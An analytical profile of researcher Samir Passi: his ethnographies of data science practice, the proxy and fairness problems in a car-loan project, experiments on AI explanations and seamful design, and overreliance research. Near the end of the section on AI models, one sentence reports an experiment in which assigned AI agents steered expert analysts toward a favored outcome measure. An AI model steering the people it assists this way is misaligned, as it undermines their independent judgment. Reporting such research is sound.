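# Samir Passi: from fieldwork on data science at Cornell to research on overreliance at Microsoft

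## Education, doctoral research and the move to Microsoft

Samir Passi is a social scientist who studies how people build, judge and use data-driven systems. As a doctoral researcher at Cornell University, he studied how people do data science in practice. At Microsoft, he has mainly studied how people come to rely on AI systems, including when those systems are wrong. He had begun to study this reliance by 2021.

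Passi first trained as an engineer, studying information and communication technology at the Dhirubhai Ambani Institute (DA-IICT) in Gandhinagar, India, according to UC Irvine's *Samir Passi*, a biography from his Cornell years. He then took a research master's at Maastricht University in the Netherlands in science and technology studies, which examines how people and institutions produce scientific knowledge and technical systems. Before Cornell he also worked in Amsterdam as a researcher in the eHumanities group of the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences. The earliest paper in dblp's *Samir Passi*, his page in a computer science bibliography, dates from 2013. He wrote it with Almila Akdag Salah, Sally Wyatt and Andrea Scharnhorst, and it maps a research network devoted to studying the internet. At Cornell he joined the Department of Information Science.

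Passi most likely moved to Microsoft between August 2021 and June 2022, though the evidence is indirect. In August 2021 VentureBeat covered an experiment on explanations of AI behavior that he had carried out with Upol Ehsan and others, and described the team as researchers from Cornell, IBM and the Georgia Institute of Technology. In June 2022 Microsoft published a review of research on overreliance by Passi and Mihaela Vorvoreanu. It is the earliest of his reports on the company's page for *Fostering appropriate reliance on GenAI* (2025), by Vorvoreanu, Passi and colleagues. He may have joined Microsoft before August 2021, since researchers often give the university where a project began even after they have left it.

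By 2026, Passi was working at Microsoft as a contract AI researcher employed by KForce, a staffing company, according to the speaker biography that Data & Society (2026) posted for an August event. Data & Society, a research institute concerned with the social effects of technology, had named him an affiliate in May 2023. His papers list one affiliation or the other. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026), a year-long study of cancer specialists who work with AI, lists him under Microsoft, while *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists him under Data & Society.

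### Collaborators and basic terms

Passi wrote papers about data science with three people at Cornell, including Steven Jackson and Phoebe Sengers. Jackson studies breakdown and repair, and has written, for example, about artists who improvise when their technology fails. He and Passi wrote *Data Vision* (2017) and *Trust in Data Science* (2018). The 2018 paper drew on Passi's six months of fieldwork in a company. Sengers works on human-computer interaction and on the cultural assumptions that designers build into technology. Her papers with Passi are *Making data science systems work* (2020) and a 2021 paper on how people find meaning in algorithmic results.

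Solon Barocas, who works on discrimination in machine learning, had shown with Andrew Selbst that an employer's choice of what a hiring model predicts can affect whether the model disadvantages a protected group. He and Passi took up the same concern in *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019), which also draws on the company fieldwork.

In supervised machine learning, a program finds patterns that connect the details of past cases to their recorded outcomes, then uses those patterns to predict outcomes for new cases. The outcome it predicts is called the target variable. Someone has to choose it, and it has to be measurable. Passi and Barocas give the example of an employer who wants "good" sales staff. The employer may have personable people in mind, but being personable is hard to define and harder to measure. Sales figures are easy to monitor, so the model predicts those instead, and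 a "good" applicant becomes one who will probably sell a lot. Sales figures are a proxy here, a measurable substitute for something that can't be measured directly.

Testing can fail to detect a bad proxy. Some models for policing and criminal justice use arrests as a proxy for crime, although arrests give a racially biased picture of who commits it. A model learns that bias from its training data. The test data usually come from the same kind of records, so a high score shows only that the model predicts arrests well. Passi and Barocas point out that if both datasets contain the same errors, nobody can tell from the scores when the model is making mistakes.

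Overreliance means that users accept incorrect AI output. Microsoft defines it in much the same way in its documentation for the 365 Copilot assistant, with the example of a doctor who accepts a wrong output. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a review of how large companies respond to AI risks, includes this passage. Users can also disregard correct output, which Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu (2024) call under-reliance in *Appropriate Reliance on Generative AI*. They treat both as inappropriate.

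### *Data Vision*: how students learn to analyze data

Passi's method at Cornell was ethnography, in which a researcher spends a long time among the people under study, watching them, often taking part, keeping field notes and conducting interviews. The fieldwork for *Data Vision* took place at a large university on the US East Coast. In fall 2014 one of the two authors, presumably Passi, enrolled in a graduate machine-learning class and spent four months in a section of about 80 students. The fieldwork continued in spring 2015 with three two-hour digital humanities workshops, where between nine and thirteen participants learned to analyze texts by computer.

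One lesson in the machine-learning class dealt with clustering, or sorting items into groups whose members resemble each other more than they resemble outsiders. The instructor showed a picture of dots and asked how many clusters the students saw. Most said three. He showed them the three groups they had in mind, then told them the number was unclear because he had never said what made two dots similar. The students had assumed that nearness on the page meant similarity. He then showed two ways to divide the same dots into two clusters and two ways to divide them into three.

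Then he taught a method. It judges the similarity of two clusters by their most similar members. If similarity means nearness, the distance between clusters X and Y is

D(X, Y) = the smallest d(x, y) for any dot x in X and any dot y in Y,

where d is the ordinary distance between two dots. The instructor drew eight dots and treated each as a cluster of its own. Of all the dots, dot 2 lay nearest to dot 1, so the class merged the two into cluster A. Dots 3 and 4 became cluster B, and the other four paired off into C and D. To decide what to merge with A, the students compared the distances from dot 2 to dots 4, 5 and 7. Dot 5, which belonged to C, was the closest. So A joined C, B joined D, and a last merger put all eight dots into a single cluster.

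Passi and Jackson stress how mechanical this exercise was. The students followed fixed rules to compare dots by eye in a drawing. Nobody told them what the dots stood for, and they didn't ask. Their description seems right for the eight dots, but the lesson as a whole was less mechanical. The instructor had first shown that the answer depends on the choice of similarity measure, then settled on one and moved on. He also started with dot 1, whereas the textbook method starts with the closest pair anywhere in the data.

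In the humanities workshops, the group spent most of its time making judgment calls. They chose to work on English Gothic novels because a complete digital set looked easier to get than the alternatives, though only one student had a research interest in the genre. Next they had to decide whether a novel counted as Gothic because the word was in its title, because a library had tagged it that way, or because the literary world agreed that it was. They passed the question to one of the library's digital curators, and at the next session they had 131 novels as plain-text files.

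One student asked whether they could make a file for each novel containing only the characters' direct speech. The group wrote a short program that cut the text at every quotation mark and labeled every second piece as speech. It made only one cut in the first novel they tried, and most of the students thought something had gone wrong with the program. After scrolling through the book, they concluded that it did not use quotation marks for speech and that the single mark was an error by the software that had converted the scanned pages to text. Some authors marked speech with a row of hyphens instead. But hyphens also marked unfinished sentences, and the scanning software had turned ordinary dashes into hyphens too. The group decided to stick to quotation marks to keep things simple.

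They then ran the program on all the novels, and it returned up to about 600 pieces per book. Nobody knew how many to expect, but some students reasoned that the number should be even because quotation marks come in pairs. It was odd for almost half of the novels. The students searched five novels by hand and found an even number of marks in them, which made the odd counts harder to explain.

A passage from Ann Radcliffe's *The Mysteries of Udolpho* resolved it. The passage has four quotation marks, which divide the text into five pieces. In general, 2k marks produce 2k + 1 pieces, which is always odd. The odd results had therefore been right, and the even ones came from more scanning errors, formatting problems and differences in how authors wrote. The session ended without a program that could reliably pick out speech.

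Even the corrected check is weak, so someone has to look at the books themselves. A novel that marks all its speech with hyphens contains no quotation marks, so the program returns it as one piece. Because one is an odd number, the book passes with all of its dialogue missing. Two stray marks in one book also leave the number of pieces odd, but they swap the speech and narration labels on everything between them. A single stray mark does make the number even, but the number doesn't show where the mark is.

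From these cases Passi and Jackson draw a distinction between rule-bound and rule-based work. They argue that data analysis is rule-based, meaning that analysts start from formal methods but have to work out how each one fits their data. In rule-bound work, they would only have to carry out the steps of a method correctly. Passi and Jackson take a comparison with chess from the sociologist Andrew Abbott. A player can learn from a list how a rook moves, but applying that rule depends on where the pieces stand in a particular game. They use the term "data vision" for the combined skill of putting the world into a form that algorithms can process and knowing when, how and why to improvise around the standard methods.

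Passi and Jackson consider two easy ways to explain away what happened in the workshop. One is that the files were just bad. They answer that analysts deal with inconsistent and incomplete data every day and that clean datasets exist only in theory, which is hard to dispute. The other is that the students were just beginners. They answer that learning to recognize and avoid beginners' mistakes is a large part of becoming a professional. That is true, but the fieldwork covered only learners and their teachers. An experienced analyst might have counted the cuts correctly and looked for scanning errors at the outset, and three workshops cannot show how much judgment would still have been needed after that.

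Papers tend to go straight from question to data to result. In *Data Vision*, Passi and Jackson advise analysts to describe the key decisions in between, which in the workshop would have included choosing the novels and ignoring hyphens. Readers could then judge the result better, and students could learn things that practitioners otherwise pass on in hallway conversations.

Passi returned to this point nine years later, by which time AI could also do the analysis. For *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), he and Ranjit Singh of Data & Society did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents, programs that plan and carry out multi-step tasks, on ordinary research work. They write that a phrase like "removed outliers" in a published paper can hide consequential judgments about which measurements counted as errors. Scientists who delegate an analysis to an agent also delegate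 some of those judgments, and the final result may not show how the agent made them. This connects his two questions, because a scientist can hardly know whether to rely on such a result without knowing what analytical choices went into it.

In 2017 Passi and Jackson acknowledged that classrooms are only one step in the making of a data analyst, and named industry, research centers, startups and hackathons as places to study next. Analysts in a company work in teams with very large datasets, and they also deal with managers, marketers and clients. That same year Passi went to work as a data scientist at a company and did his ethnography there.

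## Two projects inside a corporate data science team

Passi worked from June to November 2017 at a multi-billion-dollar US e-commerce and media company that owned more than 100 smaller businesses, in fields such as health, law and cars. Its central data science team had eight to eleven members, including him, and built models for these businesses. After technical and behavioral interviews, the company hired him as an intern for his data science skills, knowing that he had come mainly to do research. Employees could refuse to take part, or let him take notes but decline an interview. The company could limit what he collected but left the analysis to the researchers. He collected more than 50 interviews and 400 pages of field notes.

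After about two months he was running two projects of his own, which do not appear in the papers from 2018 and 2019. Doing the job let him join detailed conversations about technical problems. But his fellow data scientists were surprised when he asked them to explain routine work he plainly understood. Business staff were reluctant to criticize his team to his face and told him things like "your team did its best." He had to remind them that he was interviewing them for research and promise not to pass their complaints on to his bosses. Even so, the complaints in the published papers may be milder than what people really thought.

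### From "lead quality" to a credit score

One of the company's businesses collected information about people who wanted to finance a car but had poor credit or a short credit history. Each record, or lead, included details such as the person's address, job and housing costs. Car dealers bought the leads and contacted the people. Passi and Barocas follow a project that began when a manager wanted to "improve the quality" of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

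Staff disagreed about what quality meant. Some looked at the applicant's salary, while others asked whether the dealer had the car the applicant wanted. They all agreed that a good lead brought the dealer business, so quality came to mean financeability, or whether the applicant could get a loan. But dealers had different rules for approving loans, so one might finance an applicant another would turn away. The task therefore became matching each lead with the dealer most likely to finance the applicant.

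A matching model would have to learn from dealers' past decisions, but dealers had little incentive to share them, and few did. The data scientists advised the business staff to invest in collecting data on these decisions. In the meantime, both teams looked for something else to predict.

They settled on credit scores. The company had approximate score ranges from business partners for about 100,000 of roughly a million leads, and these ranges improved predictions of who would get a loan. US law barred the company from getting exact scores from credit bureaus without the applicant's consent, and applicants had no reason to give it, since the company did not make lending decisions. The new plan was to train a model on the leads that had ranges and use it to predict scores for the other 90%.

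The ranges did not line up, so one partner might put a score of 490 in the range 476–525 and another in 451–500. The business analysts then simplified the task. Market research, and to some extent word of mouth, indicated that applicants with scores above 500 were much more likely to get a loan, so the model only had to sort leads into those below 500 and those above. The team no longer had to reconcile ranges like 376–425 and 401–450, because both lie below 500. But the range 476–525 includes scores on both sides of 500, and a great many leads were in it.

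The data scientist on the project tried many ways to separate these leads, but his results were at best slightly better than a coin flip. Free tax data by zip code didn't help. The team considered buying data from Experian, a credit bureau, but he could not tell beforehand whether it would help, and they decided against buying it. The project stopped two months later.

He blamed the data. One of the business analysts thought the problem itself was too hard, because people have bad credit for thousands of reasons, such as gambling or divorce, that a lead does not record. The same analyst had explained that the company wanted credit scores because two people with the same age, income and housing payment could have very different scores, and a dealer might finance only one of them. That is a good reason to want the scores, but also a reason to doubt that anyone could predict them from those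 three facts.

The project's original aim was to give dealers better leads, but by the end the analyst was describing its failure as an inability to sort people with credit scores around 500. Passi and Barocas describe a "chain of proxies" in which the credit score stood in for the dealer's decision, the decision stood in for financeability, and financeability stood in for lead quality. Each step had a practical reason, but each also changed what the project was about.

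It also changed who might get a loan. If an applicant had a score of 480 and a dealer had lent to similar people before, a matching model could send the lead to that dealer, while the cutoff at 500 would keep it from every dealer. Matching is clearly better for this applicant. But a matching model learns from dealers' past decisions, so if a dealer has unfairly turned down some kinds of people, the model will learn to send that dealer fewer of them. With the cutoff, the dealer would also receive leads unlike those it had financed before, as long as they scored above 500, and might start to consider them.

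Passi and Barocas conclude that neither version is plainly fairer. Matching looks better if the goal is to widen each applicant's chances, and the cutoff may look better if the goal is to counter dealers' biases. Their case for the cutoff seems weaker. The analysts chose 500 because dealers tended to reject people below it, so the cutoff repeats part of the dealers' past behavior and applies it even to dealers who had been more generous. Matching could also leave people out, since a company that set a minimum chance of approval would still send some leads to no dealer. The staff did not debate any of this and based their choices on business needs, cost and the data they had.

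### The same project with a different ending

In *Trust in Data Science*, Passi and Jackson describe a car-loan project that got further. It is evidently the same project under different pseudonyms, since both papers quote, in nearly identical words and from an interview on the same day, the analyst's remark about two people with the same age, income and housing payment. In this account, the data scientist deleted every lead in the 476–525 range and then reached an accuracy of 76%.

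The business team disliked the number and did not understand how the model, a neural network, arrived at its answers. The data scientist overwhelmed them with formulas when he tried to explain it, and he thought that understanding the model's decisions was "not that important." His director proposed a pilot to test whether lenders found the leads any better, but the business team did not trust the model enough to try one.

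The two accounts are compatible because the coin-flip result came from attempts to sort the leads around 500, while the 76% came from a model that did not have to sort them. But anyone who reads only the 2019 paper will think the project failed for lack of data, whereas the 2018 paper attributes the failure mainly to the business team's distrust.

The 76% is also less impressive than it looks. Passi and Jackson compare it with a chance level of 50%, but in a footnote they define accuracy as the share of leads the model placed above 500 that really were above 500. Statisticians call this precision, and its chance level is the share of all the leads that are above 500. If that share were 70%, a model that put every lead in the upper class would score 70%. In addition, the data scientist could delete the hard cases only because he already knew their ranges. The company wanted the model for leads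 without any score information, and he could not have known which of those to leave out.

### Predicting which customers will leave

Another of the company's businesses sold online customer-management services to clients such as medical and dental practices. It wanted to predict which clients would cancel, known as churn. One data scientist had built a model from two years of monthly subscription records, and it reached about 20% accuracy. A colleague used daily records of what customers did on the platform and reached about 30%, even though the company overwrote those records every day and so kept no history.

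Here too, accuracy meant precision, the share of flagged customers who went on to cancel. For the better model, it was about 30%. A business analyst who had expected 80% or 90% told Passi that his expectations were "shattered." But whether 30% is poor depends on how many customers cancel overall. If 3% of all customers cancel, those the model flagged are ten times as likely to cancel as the average customer.

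The data scientists argued that people cancel for reasons that no dataset records, and that a few correct predictions were better than none. They stopped labeling customers as likely or unlikely to leave and instead ranked them by estimated probability of leaving. Their director said this would "deemphasize the 30%." The ranking did not improve the predictions, but staff with limited time can start at the top of the list.

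The chief technology officer of the business that had asked for the model had a different priority. Suppose, he said, that his staff contacted 2,700 customers a month and that 500 customers were about to leave. He wanted to be sure first that all 500 were among the people contacted, and to cut down on wasted contacts later. Two standard measures describe what he wanted:

recall = leavers contacted ÷ all leavers

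precision = leavers contacted ÷ all customers contacted

If a model could shorten his list to 1,000 names and keep all 500 leavers on it, recall would stay at 100% and precision would rise from 18.5% to 50%. But the data scientists concentrated on excluding customers who were going to stay. The last row of the table shows an invented list that does well by their standard.

| Customers contacted | Leavers among them | Recall | Precision | Contacted without need |
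|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,700 | 500 | 100% | 18.5% | 2,200 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 100% | 50% | 500 |
| 300 | 150 | 30% | 50% | 150 |

The list of 300 wastes the fewest contacts, but it misses 350 of the people the executive most wanted to reach. The last row shows that the data scientists' approach does not necessarily serve both goals, though Passi and Jackson report that the data scientists thought it did.

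When the data scientists presented their results, the business analysts called them useful within minutes. They based this on a list of the customer attributes that most influenced the model's predictions, many of which they already watched. Accuracy came up once in an hour, and nobody looked at any individual customer's account. One analyst asked why an attribute that the business considered important was not in the top ten. The project manager replied that the business might already be acting on it, so it no longer helped to predict who would leave. That is possible, but it meant that comparing the list with what the business expected could only count in the model's favor.

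The analysts agreed to a pilot. One business was willing to try a model with 30% precision, while another refused to try one with 76%. The two figures can't be compared because they come from different tasks, but people in both meetings cared a good deal about whether the model made sense to them.

### Deciding what to trust

Passi and Jackson sort these disagreements into four tensions. The first is over numbers, which looked definite but meant different things to data scientists and business staff. The second is over intuition, because people trust a model that agrees with what they know but also want it to tell them something new. On another project, business staff called a model a failure because its results completely matched what they already knew.

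The third tension concerns the data. Early in the car-loan project, the data scientist noticed that more than 50,000 applicants earned over $5,000 a month. He assumed this was an error, because he did not expect people with such incomes to need this kind of loan, and planned to fix it. His superiors told him to leave the data alone, since a person with a good salary may have debts or a past bankruptcy. The last tension concerns models that nobody can fully explain. The data scientists could describe how a neural network works in general, but most of the business staff wanted to know why it made a particular decision.

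Staff had two ways of dealing with such doubts. In what Passi and Jackson call "algorithmic witnessing," data scientists retrace the technical steps and try to reproduce the result. In "deliberative accountability," people with different kinds of expertise discuss whether the data, assumptions and results make sense for the purpose. The salary episode is a good argument for using both. The data scientist could have removed 50,000 genuine records, and a colleague who repeated his steps would have got the same result. But the churn meeting suggests that a group can also talk itself into accepting a model it has barely examined.

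In *Making data science systems work*, Passi and Sengers (2020) ask how people decide that a system works. They follow one corporate project, again drawing on six months of fieldwork with a data science team. The people involved negotiated what the system should do, how it should do it and how to judge it. They used existing technologies as reference points, and how they balanced business and data science goals affected how well the system worked. Their idea of a working system also kept changing as they solved problems. The car-loan project changed in the same way. Once the analysts had proposed the cutoff, a working model had to tell a score of 490 from one of 510, which nobody had asked for at the start.

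### Other companies, and AI as the analyst

Most of this evidence comes from one observer at one company. Passi and Barocas say they saw similar dynamics in several other projects and chose the car-loan case because the work of formulating the problem was especially visible there. Passi and Jackson also call their two cases broadly representative of many more. This makes it less likely that they picked unusual cases, but the other projects were at the same company. Passi and Jackson accept that things may go differently elsewhere, depending, for example, on who makes the final decision and whether data scientists have room to make mistakes. No one measured what happened to borrowers, so the comparison between matching and the cutoff remains a thought experiment.

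*Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues, 2025), based on interviews with fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare, offers better evidence that the pattern is common. It calls the car-loan team's change of target variable "swapping" and documents it elsewhere. One researcher who wanted to predict complications of diabetes began with heart disease, found it hard to predict, and switched to kidney function. But some of the model's inputs were kidney measurements closely related to the new target, so it was unclear whether the model had found anything real.

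The interviews also suggest that data scientists think harder about their targets than the car-loan case might suggest. One had a model that predicted celiac test results with good accuracy, but dropped the project after realizing that doctors had tested only patients who already looked ill, while the clinic meant to use the model on everyone. Still, Guerdan and colleagues found that people were generally more willing to compromise on whether a target measured the right thing than on how well they could predict it. The interviewers recruited participants through professional contacts and relied on their recollections of their own work, so the study lacks the day-to-day detail of Passi's, but it covers many more workplaces.

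AI models can now do part of this work. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) cites Passi and Barocas and tests whether AI models avoid one mistake in formulating a problem. Staff on a child-welfare hotline have to decide which reports to investigate, so they need to know how much danger a child would be in if nobody intervened. The records show what happened after staff had intervened for some of the children. A model that predicts the recorded outcomes may therefore give a low risk to the children whom an investigation would help. If X is the details on record, Y the recorded outcome and Y(0) the outcome without intervention, the hotline needs E[Y(0) | X] but the model estimates E[Y | X]. One remedy is to train only on cases that staff did not investigate. This works if those cases are comparable to the investigated ones after accounting for X, and if cases similar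 to the investigated ones sometimes went uninvestigated.

Zhang and Coston asked eleven models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write the code for this task and for similar ones in healthcare and job training. They judged the code without running it. The six older models never handled the problem correctly in child welfare or healthcare unless the prompt gave some guidance. The five newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, did so in 23% of their child-welfare answers and 2% of their healthcare answers. In another 57% of the child-welfare answers, they mentioned the problem but did not fix it in the code, though most of those answers included a warning that the predictions were not estimates of risk without intervention.

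The newer models did much better when the prompt explained in ordinary language how the decisions affected outcomes and how staff would use the predictions. With that context, they answered correctly 448 of 450 times across the three settings. The result fits what Passi saw at the company, where the business analysts knew things about dealers and borrowers that were not in the data. It also shows that, for this mistake at least, someone with that knowledge can pass it on in a few sentences. Zhang and Coston did not test whether the models would detect a poor proxy, such as a credit score used to measure the quality of a lead.

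People may not correct the models' choices, either. Zhang and Coston cite an experiment by Anthropic in which AI agents helped expert analysts. The experimenters randomly assigned each agent an outcome measure to favor, and 92% of the analysts chose the one assigned to their agent.

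## Experiments on how people read AI explanations

The business staff in the car-loan project refused to pilot a model whose decisions nobody could explain to them. The field of explainable AI develops methods and designs meant to help people understand why an AI system gave an output. An explanation of a loan decision, for example, might list the details of the application that counted most. Researchers in the field hope that people who can see the reasons will be better at judging when the system is right.

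Passi co-wrote two studies that complicate this hope, both led by Upol Ehsan of Georgia Tech. They came out as preprints in 2021 and 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and in final form in 2024. The systems in them, a robot in a simple game and a model that screens loan applications, also date from before ChatGPT.

### Three robots and a river of lava

Ehsan and Mark Riedl suggested in *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020) that engineers and lay people might read the same explanation differently. In *The Who in XAI* (2024), Ehsan, Passi and colleagues tested this by comparing 96 undergraduates from an AI course at a US university with 83 people who reported no knowledge of programming or AI. The second group came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Everyone was 25 or younger, and the groups had similar levels of education.

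The participants imagined they were space explorers trapped under a protective dome. Their only food lay beyond a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava, and they depended on robots they could not control to fetch it. They watched six videos of three robots succeeding and failing at this task.

All three robots made exactly the same moves, because the same program controlled them. Through practice, the program had learned a number for each move in each situation, called a Q-value, which estimates how much good the move will do in the long run. It always picked the highest:

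chosen move = the a with the largest Q(s, a),

where s is the current situation and a is a possible move.

The robots differed only in their commentary. One gave reasons in everyday language. Another only announced its moves, with lines such as "I will move right." The last displayed its current Q-values without labels, so viewers did not know what the numbers measured or which move each one belonged to.

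Participants then ranked the robots from first to third, with no ties, in five ways: how understandable their explanations were, how much confidence they inspired, how intelligent they seemed, how friendly they seemed, and how much they deserved a second chance after failing. They also had to justify each ranking in writing, and Ehsan and Passi analyzed these answers.

The robot that gave reasons did best overall. Its odds of getting a higher rank were 5.5 times those of the robot that only announced its moves, whose odds were 2.66 times those of the robot that showed numbers. The AI students clearly preferred reasons to announcements in all five rankings, but people without an AI background did so only for friendliness, and not for understandability.

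Some of the winner's appeal also had little to do with its reasons. It made remarks such as "I'm not just winning at life, I'm biwinning!", and participants wrote that they liked its personality and were rooting for it.

The groups differed most over the other two robots. The table gives the one that each group ranked higher.

| Ranking | AI students | People without an AI background |
|---|---|---|
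| Understandability | Announcements | Announcements |
| Confidence | No clear difference | Announcements |
| Intelligence | Numbers | No clear difference |
| Friendliness | Announcements | Announcements |
| Second chance | No clear difference | Announcements |

The students' odds of placing the numbers robot higher were 2.15 times the other group's across all five rankings, and almost nine times the other group's on understandability alone.

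### Faith in numbers

The students found the announcements easier to understand, yet they thought the robot with the numbers was more intelligent. Both robots relied on the same calculations, but many students took the numbers as a sign that an algorithm was at work. One student admitted not understanding the method of the robot with the numbers but could see that it "was using some mathematical calculations," and saw no sign of decision-making in the robot that announced its moves.

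Students also expected the numbers to help them find faults. One wrote, "As an engineer, I want to fix things," and called numbers concrete and objective, unlike language. The students had already taken exams on the kind of learning the robots used, but only a few worked out what the numbers were.

Some people without an AI background were impressed for nearly the opposite reason. "Because I could not understand [the robot's] output, I deemed it to be intelligent," one wrote. Others associated numbers with precision. This group liked that they could check the announcements, since the robot said it would go right and then went right.

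Ehsan and colleagues call the attitude of both groups "unwarranted faith in numbers." They are clearly right about intelligence, since robots that make the same moves for the same reasons are equally intelligent. Their claim that the students overrated the numbers as a tool for finding faults is less convincing. The program chose its moves by these numbers, and if they had been labeled, an engineer could have seen which moves it had nearly made. But the engineer could not have learned from them why the program had come to value one move over another.

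The method may also have made the effect look bigger than it was. The correct answer about intelligence was a three-way tie, but the rules did not allow ties. Participants who thought the robots were equally intelligent still had to put one first, and they had only the commentary to base that choice on. The researchers had also told them to pay special attention to the explanations. The written answers show that some people did believe the numbers meant intelligence, but we can't tell from the rankings how many did.

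The study also cannot show that AI training caused the differences between the groups, because the students and the online workers may have differed in other ways, such as how much they used AI. The students were undergraduates taking a course, although the headline of VentureBeat's 2021 article said that "even experts" were too quick to rely on AI explanations.

The word "rely" in the headline is also wrong. Participants said what they thought of the robots, but they never had to choose one, overrule one or act on its output. The study therefore supports claims about perceived intelligence and confidence, but not about overreliance. Someone could rank the numbers robot first for intelligence and still refuse to follow it. To measure overreliance, researchers have to look at what people do when the AI is wrong. For *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational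 Language Models* (2026), for example, researchers planted plausible errors in a chatbot's answers and checked how far those errors carried over into users' finished work.

### Seams

An explanation can describe a model correctly and still leave out what the user most needs to know. *Seamful XAI*, which Passi co-wrote with Ehsan, Liao and colleagues (2022), gives the example of Nadia, a loan officer whose software has rejected Ahmed, one of the bank's best customers. The software lists the factors behind its decision, and none of them looks wrong. But it was last updated in 2020, when applicants could have no more than three active loans. The limit rose to five in 2021, and Ahmed has four. If Nadia knew the software was using the old limit, she could ask for a manual review.

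Ehsan and colleagues call the outdated limit a seam, a mismatch between what an AI system's designers assumed and the conditions in which people use it. The term comes from earlier research on computers built into everyday surroundings. Designers usually try to make technology seamless, so that users never have to think about how it works. Advocates of "seamful" design argue that some seams are worth revealing. For instance, a map of the Wi-Fi signal in a home lets people avoid the spots where it is weak.

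Ehsan and colleagues developed a three-step process for finding seams, ideally before a product is in use:

1. The team imagines breakdowns by asking what could go wrong. In Nadia's case, the software might reject a good customer and she might accept its decision.
2. The team asks what it could do to *cause* the breakdown, a technique that engineers use in high-risk fields such as nuclear power. It looks for answers in six stages of the system's life: data collection, training, testing, the data users enter, the use of the output, and updates. It then writes down each seam as an expectation and a reality. Here, the designers expected the software's rules to match current policy, but in reality the policy changed first.
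3. The team decides which seams to show. A seam has to help the user act on the AI's recommendation, justify rejecting it, or adapt it to another purpose. Otherwise the team can leave it hidden.

They tried this with 43 people, mostly researchers, designers, data scientists and product managers, but also five loan officers. The video sessions lasted 65 minutes on average. Each participant received Nadia's dilemma without the solution, along with sample breakdowns and seams based on conversations with loan officers. They worked through the steps on a virtual whiteboard, then applied the idea to a project from their own field.

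The participants came up with 85 seams and chose to reveal 47. One loan officer pointed out that reports from different credit bureaus can conflict, and another that an updated model may still not comply with policy. Of the 47 seams, 35 concerned the system in use rather than its development. The researchers had expected this and devoted three of the six stages to use, which probably raised the number somewhat. Participants also mentioned examples from their own fields, such as airline pricing software built on data from before the Covid-19 pandemic, and cancer treatment software trained in North America but used in South Asia, where power cuts affect how doctors plan radiation doses.

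Many participants liked being asked to cause a failure, because they were used to jumping straight to solutions. They also found it useful to write what they expected beside what happened, and to have a way to choose among problems. One data scientist said that data scientists understand the AI because they build it, and that the black box is "everything around it." The data scientist in the car-loan project had much the same problem, mistaking 50,000 genuine salaries for errors.

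They also had reservations. At first they found it hard to phrase a seam so that a user could do something about it. They expected product teams and ethics teams to disagree about what to reveal. Several wanted to know how many decisions a given seam affected, which the process does not show.

Participants gave these opinions after trying the process for about an hour, with its inventors guiding them. No one built the loan software or gave a real loan officer a list of its seams, so the exercise can't show whether a team would find the seams that matter in a working product, whether its company would agree to reveal them, or whether users would make better decisions as a result. Nadia's example is persuasive because the mismatch is real and explains her rejection, but an officer who saw a list of possible mismatches with every decision might start overruling correct decisions. Ehsan and colleagues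 describe their findings as "formative rather than evaluative."

One objection to the example is that a bank that knows its software uses an old limit should just correct it. Ehsan and colleagues agree that teams should fix the seams they can, but note that updates sometimes have to wait, for regulatory or other reasons. Revealing a seam makes the most sense while the fix is delayed.

### Explanations from language models

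Language models can now write explanations for almost any system. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) tested adding such explanations to the charts that existing methods produce to explain a model's predictions. In the study, 128 people saw seven charts, on subjects such as credit risk and faulty circuit boards, each once alone and once with a text by GPT-5.6 Sol. On a five-point scale, the text raised average agreement with "I understand how the model works" from 3.61 to 3.96, and average trust in the prediction from 3.76 to 4.01. An earlier trial with 63 people and texts by GPT-4o found slightly larger gains.

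People whose sense of understanding rose also tended to trust the prediction more. Truss and colleagues say the texts may have helped people understand the charts, or may have created an illusion of understanding by sounding logical. They did not test comprehension, the ability to spot errors, or reliance, so they can't tell which.

Some of the texts also gave people a reason for trust unrelated to understanding the chart. According to the circuit-board text, this kind of chart had helped inspectors find 93% of defects instead of 82%. That text produced the largest gain in perceived understanding, 0.53 points, and one of the largest gains in trust.

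This experiment supports the earlier finding that the form of an explanation changes how people see a system. It also has the same limit, since it measured only perceptions. People who rarely used explainability tools gained most from the texts, whereas in the robot study people without an AI background had no clear preference for reasons over bare announcements. These results don't contradict each other, because a text that helps someone read a difficult chart serves a different purpose from a robot's running commentary.

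There is less evidence on exposing seams. *Explainable AI Reloaded* (2024) argues for the idea in the era of language models, but it cites the same exercise with 43 people as support. It calls them "real-world AI users," although only five were loan officers, the intended users of the software in the scenario.

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of seams to the gap between a chatbot's interface and the model behind it. A reply looks like one finished piece of text, but the model produces it one word or part of a word at a time. The paper's tool lets people without technical training explore this mechanism. A user can copy part of the model's internal state while it processes a sentence about the Eiffel Tower and insert it while the model processes one about the Colosseum. The model then places the Colosseum in Paris instead of Rome.

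They randomly assigned 61 non-experts to PatchLens or to Transformer Explainer, an existing teaching tool. PatchLens users correctly answered an average of 7.44 of 13 questions about language models, compared with 8.66 for Transformer Explainer users. The difference could be due to chance, so it is unclear which tool teaches more. PatchLens users explored more freely, and 21 of 32 wrote their own prompts, compared with 1 of 29 in the other group. They also found the session less mentally demanding.

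These results neither confirm nor contradict the case for revealing seams to people like Nadia. Both tools exposed the workings of a model, so the experiment did not compare showing a seam with hiding it. Nadia's problem was also different, because she needed to know that the loan limit had changed, and no view of the model's internal state would have shown her that.

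## Reviews and guidance on overreliance at Microsoft

The robot experiment recorded what people thought of AI systems. At Microsoft, Passi turned to how people use AI output, especially what happens when they accept output that is wrong. He co-wrote four reports on this between 2022 and 2025, two reviewing other researchers' work and two advising product teams. Mihaela Vorvoreanu, who leads user research at Aether, Microsoft's internal body on AI ethics and effects, worked on all four.

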